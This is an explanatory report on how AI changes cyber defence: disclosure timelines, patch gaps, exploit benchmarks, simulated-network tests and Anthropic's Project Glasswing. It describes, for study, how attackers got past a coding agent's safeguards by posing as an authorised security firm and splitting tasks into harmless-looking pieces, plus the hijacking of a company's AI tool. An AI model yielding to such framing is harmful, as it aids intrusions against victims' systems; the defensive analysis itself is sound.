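# AI developers' plans for cyber defence: giving defenders AI tools and protecting critical systems from AI-enabled attacks

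## Why the same AI skills serve attackers and defenders

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computers, networks and the services that depend on them, and limiting the damage when someone gets in. Much of it involves fixing software mistakes that let an outsider read data or take control of a machine, before attackers use them. For decades, the speed at which either side found these mistakes depended on the few people who could read code well enough to spot them. AI models can now do much of this reading, for attackers as well as defenders. In 2026 several AI developers, most prominently Anthropic and OpenAI, set out plans to give defenders their most capable models first, through restricted partnerships, vetted access, free scanning of widely used code and help for essential services such as water and power.

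To judge such plans, readers need to know how people find, report and repair a flaw, and what an attacker can do in the meantime. A hypothetical example will illustrate most of this.

### One flaw, from discovery to private report

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small open-source library, which is shared code that anyone may read and build into a product. As its maintainers, they fix the code and decide which changes to accept. The library unpacks compressed files. A company has built it into the document software it sells, and a hospital uses that software to open email attachments. Every compressed file starts with a header that gives the length of the file's name. The library reserves 256 bytes of memory for the name, then copies in as many bytes as the header specifies, without checking that they fit. If the header gives a length of 4,000, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next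 in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may get the hospital's computer to run the attacker's own instructions.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is also a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know about it or has not yet fixed it.

Before AI, there were two main ways to find a flaw like this. One was fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input and watching for crashes, and the other was having an expert read the source code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in an April 2026 post, *The zero-days are numbered*, that fuzzing covers some parts of a program badly and that expert reading works but is slow because so few people can do it. An AI model can do the reading instead. Because this library's code is public, attackers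 and defenders start from the same position. An attacker who finds the flaw keeps it secret, while a defender starts fixing it.

The model produces a candidate finding, a possible vulnerability that nobody has yet confirmed. Another part of the program may already reject long names, for example. To check, a researcher builds a file with a false length in its header and feeds it to the library. If the library crashes, that file is a proof of concept. A defender can usually stop there, but an attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Getting from a crash to control means working around the protections of a modern operating system, and often takes a second flaw. AI saves both of them time at the proof-of-concept stage, since writing the test file and interpreting the crash are programming jobs.

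Attackers and defenders therefore ask a model for the same help up to the crash, possibly in the same words. This is called dual use, because the same ability serves both defence and attack. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, consider it nowhere more evident than in cybersecurity. Developers have commercial reasons to train models heavily on code, and coding skill carries over to finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker also needs only a laptop, not the laboratory or controlled materials that a biological or radiological weapon would require.

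A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a blocking classifier, an automatic filter that judges which requests are harmful and stops the model from answering them. In the example, a request for a file that crashes the library might come from a thief or from the two volunteers. A strict filter therefore obstructs the volunteers' repair, but loosening it helps the thief break in. The filter also covers only requests that pass through the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw those copies.

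If a defender finds the flaw, the normal next step is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has arranged such disclosures since 1988, describes the steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The maker checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a fix, and a third-party coordinator can step in where needed. A model can help draft the report and sort incoming ones. At this stage the hospital doesn't know about the flaw and can do nothing about it. Coordinated disclosure therefore relies on no attacker finding the same flaw before the fix is out.

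### The 90-day limit

The weakness of private reporting was that software makers could delay fixes. Project Zero is a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. Before forming the team, its researchers had spent over a decade letting makers decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore set a 90-day limit, after which it would publish a flaw whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025 it had applied the limit to 2,131 flaws, of which 95 became public without a fix.

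Ninety days became the usual industry deadline for fixing a vulnerability before its details were published, with a further pause after a fix so that users could install it. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which began in 2021, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that one report usually covers only one link in the chain of flaws that a real attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest, it argued, could probably have found another way in. This defence depends on exploit-writing being scarce and expensive, so AI weakens it. AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because if one model can find a flaw, another can too.

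Project Zero has given more weight to the second effect. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that the team would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, with no extra time for installing fixes. The period would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Software makers had warned against an immediate cut because it would expose flaws they could not yet fix, and some might stop trying to meet the deadline. Days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its limit to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. OpenAI, by contrast, had left its timelines open-ended by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*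 (2025), because it expected models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to resolve.

Even a partial leak about a vulnerability can now be enough to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the problem, before the public patch was available. This complicates any process in which several organisations have to share a secret for weeks.

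### From patch to installation

The maintainers now write a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Here it might be a single line that rejects any name longer than 256 bytes. A model can draft it in minutes, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to sending a candidate patch with its reports where it can. Testing takes longer, because some customers may have legitimate files with longer names, which the new line would reject.

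Then the maintainers release the patch, and the public code contains a new line about the length of file names. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was and roughly what would trigger it. Specialists call this patch diffing, and they can also do it on compiled programs, without the source code. Leaving the change unlabelled does not help much. Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, however it is labelled.

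Patch diffing used to take rare skill and many hours, which helped protect defenders. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 study took attackers a month or more to exploit. In their own tests at Anthropic, a model built some exploits of this kind within hours. A successful break-in may take longer, because an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Silvanovich nevertheless advises software makers to plan as though the first exploit will appear as soon as a patch is released.

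The flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The hospital's technicians can check the entry against the software they run, but attackers read the catalogue too. Secrecy would still be worse. According to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, users are far less likely to install a fix that its maker never mentions.

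A patch protects a system only once someone has installed it, and in this example the hospital cannot install the maintainers' patch. It has to wait for the document company to build the corrected library into a new version of its product. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, named this delay the "upstream patch gap". The ordinary patch gap is the later delay between the company's release and the hospital's update.

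Silvanovich (2026) explains in *How to fix a bug in a fix* that for most large software makers, the delays in fixing a bug come from testing and delivering the update. A bad update can permanently disable a device, so makers send updates to a few users first and watch for trouble. Devices may check for updates only at intervals, and people put off restarting their computers. Many organisations are slower still. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

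AI can shorten some of the testing, but it cannot free a ward's computers for a restart at noon. Stopgaps may matter more here. If the document company has already built in a remote switch, it can stop its software from opening compressed attachments until the hospital updates, much as Apple disabled group FaceTime calls in 2019 after a serious flaw came to light.

### Who has the advantage

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to fix every flaw that matters. Mozilla's post says this has given attackers the advantage in security so far, because a browser has too many places to attack for anyone to have checked them all.

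Rough arithmetic shows the size of the defender's disadvantage. Suppose the defender has found and fixed nine in ten of a program's flaws, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of those ten is still open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the defender has fixed 99 in 100, the chance drops to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from fixing the last tenth of the flaws. Murphy and Stone report a similar result from earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, the extra effort helps attackers while total investment is low and helps defenders once it is high. This is because an unchanging system has a finite number of flaws, and a thorough enough defender can find them all.

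Real attackers and defenders do not search independently, especially if they use similar models. Because their findings overlap, a flaw is harder to keep secret, but a defender who scans first will tend to find the same flaws an attacker's model would have found. Mozilla is optimistic for a similar reason. It argues that attackers gained most from flaws that machines missed but a patient human could find, and that cheap machine discovery closes that gap.

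Defenders have other advantages too. The maker of a closed product has the source code, while an attacker must work from the compiled program. The invented library is public, so its maintainers don't have this advantage. Defenders can also rewrite the risky part of a system, isolate it or remove it. And they can scan code before release. If the maintainers had run a model over the faulty lines on the day they wrote them, they could have fixed the flaw before publishing it, and nobody would have had to install an update.

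These advantages belong mostly to whoever writes the software. The hospital did not write the library, may not know its systems contain it, and must wait for two other parties to deliver a fix. Systems also keep changing, which can introduce new flaws, and Mozilla warns that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding and add flaws as fast as models find them. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. That assumption is reasonable for browsers, which update themselves, but much less so for hospitals.

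### How developers came to plan for this

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about research funding, deployment standards and access to models. AI developers decide who gets access every time they release a model.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published on 10 December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that defence and attack often draw on the same knowledge, and that no safeguard could rule out misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". Because its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen steeply, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its internal risk framework. A model at that level can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended remote systems, or give meaningful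 help with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites.

OpenAI therefore proposed several layers of protection. It would monitor use, train models to refuse clear abuse, and block suspicious output or pass the request to a weaker model. Qualifying defenders would get tiered access to stronger capabilities. Aardvark, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches, was already in private testing, and OpenAI planned to offer it free to some non-commercial open-source projects. A new advisory group, the Frontier Risk Council, would bring in experienced defenders. Much of this was still only planned, and the company admitted that it had not decided which capabilities to offer broadly and which to restrict.

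Anthropic restricted access more tightly in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the company withheld from the public. It later added the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes certain safeguards for vetted security professionals, and OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for important open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, justifies the restricted release on the grounds that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely, and that many companies would soon have models just as capable.

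## What AI has added to cyberattacks so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both justified their plans by what attackers might soon do with models like these. It is harder to establish how much attackers have gained already. The extra ability to attack that a person or group gains from using AI is usually called offensive uplift. Measuring it properly would require watching the same attackers try the same target with and without a model, which is never possible in real intrusions. Researchers instead test what a model can do alone, reconstruct attacks that involved AI, and count how many published flaws attackers go on to use. By December 2026, the test scores had risen faster than the people who build the tests expected, while the counts of exploited flaws had changed much less.

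### Tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Many tests are capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking competitions. Someone builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. The solver scores only by breaking in and reading the flag. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 27% of its exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. Part of the increase may come from comparing a general model with one built for long programming jobs. The exercises are also easier than real work in one important respect, because each is designed to have a solution.

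*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. A model receives the code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. This is the proof-of-concept stage, and a crash usually counts as success. In June 2025 the best combinations of model and software succeeded on about 20% of the flaws, and the work also uncovered 34 zero-days. Less than a year later, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) noted in *ExploitGym* that leading models did well on many tests of this type. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) have since built a version with 920 flaws and a longer task, in which the model must find the flaw, prove it and write the patch.

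Turning a crash into a working attack takes further work. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, tests whether AI models can do that work on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each model got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. To score, the model had to read a secret value that it could reach only by running its own code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

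The main runs left out the developers' blocking classifiers. They also left out standard defences such as address randomisation, which puts a program's contents in places in memory that an attacker cannot predict. The researchers then repeated every successful task with those defences on.

| Model | Working exploits with defences off (of 898) | Of those, still working with defences on |
|---|---|---|
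| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

In May 2026, the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws, and ordinary defences stopped about 70% of the exploits it did write. These results do not establish an upper limit, though.

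Each model had one attempt per flaw, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable. In a longer run, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after six hours. The table also leaves out exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one, though a real attacker could use these too. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, often because the model had noticed a better flaw nearby.

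Computing for GPT-5.5 cost only about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit when failed attempts are included.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses fewer flaws and a harder target. It tests models on 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, with every normal defence left on. The model is given the patch, so the task resembles an attacker's work just after a fix comes out. The scoring has 16 steps, and the lowest are running the faulty code and causing a crash. At higher steps, the model has to gain control of memory inside the engine's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain damage), then outside it, and finally run its own code. A program checks each step with fresh random values, so a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer.

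Eight publicly available models routinely reached the crash but got no further. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on a single flaw, and it ran its own code there only when the researchers used OpenAI's command-line tool. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185, or 9%, in ExploitGym. The ExploitGym rate is probably lower because that test withholds the patch, sets a two-hour limit and includes many crashes found by fuzzing, which are often harmless. Success rates from either test are therefore a poor guide to the chance that a given flaw in a given product is exploitable. The ranking of models is more dependable, and on both tests the most capable ones were far ahead. Anthropic, whose model came first, supported the development of both benchmarks. However, academics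 designed ExploitGym, and ExploitBench's automatic checks leave little to judgement.

By the summer the best models had improved slightly. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing bodies, found that they averaged 20 of 41. It also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 never reached the top step of the ladder, but it got further than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, scoring 32% overall against 24%.

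### Simulated networks

Exploiting a flaw is only one step in an attack. An intruder also has to explore the network, collect passwords, move between machines and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes human experts, using either recorded times or experts' estimates. It then estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

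AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. AISI's previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not measure by how much because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI acknowledged that six tasks are a weak basis for a trend.

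AISI tests whether models can carry out whole operations by using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. In May, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later listed GPT-5.6 Sol in first place, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

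Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its one success shows that a publicly downloadable model can take over a small, weakly defended network without help. An attacker who fails can also try again cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the price of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

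On a real network, however, nine failed intrusions would probably alert someone. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a route for the model to find.

AISI removed the planted route from its next major test, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the test with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). They followed common defensive practice and expected the test to remain challenging. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took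 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get the same result about once in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had topped The Last Ones months earlier, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between it and its successors. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High".

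Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for attacks, so the test cannot show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

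AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, though nobody in that experiment was trying to get round them. The test scores are therefore a better guide to what approved users, people who have defeated the filters, or users of equally capable open-weight models could do than to what ordinary customers could do.

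### Attacks in which AI took part

Recorded attacks, unlike the tests, involve real victims and defenders, but investigators see only part of each attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes the best-known case. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

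People chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. They tricked the model by posing as a security firm doing authorised testing and splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI then did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so its operators had to check its output.

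The share of the work done by the model doesn't measure how much it added to what the attackers could do, because a state-backed group could presumably have attacked the same organisations with more staff. The group gained labour and speed. Anthropic was also the only party with the full record, and it named no victims. The case is good evidence that capable attackers found a commercial model worth using in late 2025, but weaker evidence that the model let them do anything they could not do before.

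Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that looks similar in this respect. An attacker ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network through a commercial coding assistant. The agents wrote malicious software and tested it against three companies' security products, recording each result and improving on it. They produced nearly 80 components. The same person later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sophos, which sells one of the tested products, said the methods were not new, but a dozen agents working in parallel did the kind of development work that used to need a team.

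The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is harder to classify. The Record reported in November 2026 that hackers had taken about $6.3 billion in late October and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, described long preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI.

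If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, because these attackers did not need a model to improve their skills. It is better evidence that companies are creating a different danger by giving AI tools access worth stealing. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 28 flaws in AI products that attackers had already exploited. In one product, intruders collected passwords and keys, probably including some for OpenAI and Anthropic services.

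These cases became known because the attackers used a commercial model whose developer monitored its use, or worked inside a network that a security company monitored. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves neither kind of evidence. The public record therefore probably overstates the role of commercial models, and it can't be used to estimate how common AI-assisted attacks are.

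### How many flaws attackers actually use

Counting exploited vulnerabilities avoids relying on a few striking cases. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which keeps a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks and added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. Garrity gathered 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help, and only 14 of them, or 1.3%, were on the list. That is close to the general rate of 1.4%, which is the number of newly listed vulnerabilities divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months.

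Attackers have exploited an even smaller share of the vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 such CVEs by 9 November, of which attackers had exploited two (0.45%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1.6%, so it may not differ from the general rate.

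Garrity concluded that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery were real but "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The data support a narrower claim, that a flaw found with AI is no more likely than any other to be used in an attack. They are much weaker evidence about attackers' use of AI, because they sort flaws by who found them. Most of the 1,061 flaws come from researchers who reported them, which gave software makers a chance to fix them. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw and the flaw later comes to light, nobody credits AI with the discovery. The count also leaves out attackers who use a model to exploit a flaw that a person found.

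Delays also lower the numbers. Anthropic calls published flaws a lagging indicator because it withholds details until users have had time to install a fix, and by November it had published only about a fifth of its findings. Evidence of exploitation then takes more time to appear, sometimes years. A flaw also gets onto VulnCheck's list only if someone notices and reports an attack that uses it. VulnCheck's own decoy machines detected exploitation of only 61 of the 495 flaws, and the company relied on others for the rest.

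Attackers may also not need new flaws. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's count were in website-management systems, many of them in add-ons for WordPress, where known weaknesses are plentiful and owners are slow to update. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual study of more than 22,000 breaches, which found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability. That share had risen by more than half in a year, making exploited vulnerabilities the most common way in, but most breaches still began another way.

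If AI were already speeding up attacks on a large scale, the time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation should be getting shorter. The evidence is mixed. Garrity found that the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Yet the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at about 200, much as in the two previous years. The speed-up seems to have come after the first month, whereas one would expect models that can build an exploit in hours to speed up attacks sooner after publication.

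The amount of published exploit code is also a poor guide to what AI has added to cyberattacks. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

However, attackers also benefit when defenders patch more slowly. In Verizon's study, the median time to patch rose to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on the American government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

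## Project Glasswing, a restricted model for selected defenders

By early 2026 Anthropic was testing a model, Claude Mythos, that convinced the company attackers would soon get faster, which would make slow patching more harmful. News of the model got out in March, when Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post that called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% because investors feared that such models would reduce demand for ordinary security products. According to Axios, Anthropic also privately warned senior American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

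On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at breaking software to its strong programming and reasoning. Other companies' models were gaining the same strengths, so keeping one model private would only delay attackers' access to similar abilities. Anthropic thought the delay was worthwhile because securing the world's software might take years, while the best models would probably improve greatly within months. With a head start, the makers of widely used software could fix flaws before many attackers were able to look for them.

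The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on its filters. It planned to test new ones on a forthcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. It hoped to eventually offer everyone Mythos-class models, which are about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Anthropic illustrated the model's abilities with three examples, all of flaws that maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. This is a known weakness of fuzzing, which can run a line repeatedly without supplying the input that makes it fail. The model also linked several flaws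 in the core of Linux so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

Anthropic said it had found thousands more zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. It could not describe them without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The string reveals nothing about the document, but in practice no other document will produce it. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes its description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

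### Who received access

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic expected partners to search source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on one's own systems.

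The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

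The credits are for Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. At first they were used mostly to find flaws. The cash, equal to 4% of the credits' face value, was meant to help open-source maintainers cope with the change.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members among the first 50. Many were vendors whose code a large number of other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use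 the model.

Choosing members by how many people depend on their code makes sense when places are scarce, because one repair in a common product can protect thousands of users. However, outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic applied this rule. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems*, Anthropic did not publish a full list of members, citing security. The same article cites a Financial Times report that the new members included NATO, Samsung, the login company Okta and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

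In June, Anthropic said it expected the defenders' head start to end within 6 to 12 months, when many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models. It warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also said its help for defenders would gradually shift from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### What the partners found

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, and did so after 45. By then about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, a total Anthropic added up from the partners' own counts. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

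Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in the systems its service depends on most, and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, which matters because false alarms waste its engineers' time. Anthropic's account doesn't include either rate.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This result is easier to check because Firefox's source code, including the repairs, is public. It is also stronger evidence of better security than most of the other totals, since it counts repairs as well as discoveries.

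One Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times as many patches as usual, Microsoft said its monthly number of patches would keep growing for some time, and Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

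The public CVE catalogue covers the same months and does not depend on Anthropic's totals. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that notable organisations published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing fits Glasswing, but it does not show how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview and how much from other models. Anthropic itself said that many organisations outside the programme had begun scanning their code with publicly available models.

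The June figure is also far below the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had reported by May. There may be ordinary reasons for much of the difference. A company that repairs a flaw on its own servers often has no reason to publish a CVE, because no customer needs to install anything. A software maker may also group several flaws into one entry, and some of the flaws were presumably still unpatched.

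### The figure of 129,000

On 6 October Anthropic published a much larger total. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source code had added 5,500 by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical.

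The count of serious flaws rose from 10,000 after one month to about 33,000 after four, while membership roughly quadrupled. October's total of 129,000 is not directly comparable with May's 10,000 because it also includes less serious flaws. Even the counts of serious flaws are only loosely comparable, since the organisations behind them may differ and some of the later findings may not have been rated yet.

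The October figure came from a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic therefore called it a likely undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Five times the partners' total of 129,000 would be about 645,000 vulnerabilities. This estimate would hold if a fifth of the partners answered and the others had found as many each. But partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, and those who joined in June had at most two months to find anything by the end of July. The multiplier is a guess about the partners who did not reply, so it deserves much less weight than the 129,000.

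"Verified" also covers a range of standards. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Glasswing* that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used open-source data-transfer tool curl, received five Mythos findings marked as confirmed, and that only one low-severity flaw remained after hours of checking. This is a tiny sample, and outside reviewers upheld about nine in ten of the serious open-source findings they had checked by May. They agreed less often with the model's severity ratings, keeping 62% of the 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical at that level. The partners' own code has had no comparable public review. As Cornelißen points out, when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches a flaw it found in its own software, outsiders can't count it.

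The most important gap is in the data on repairs. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners who answered said how many flaws they had patched. Partners who had patched most of their findings had the least reason to withhold the number, so even a complete account of the answers might make the repair rate look higher than it is. The low repair rate in Anthropic's open-source scans cannot substitute for the missing figures, because those scans are a separate set of data and volunteers repairing a shared library work under very different conditions from a company's staff repairing its own product.

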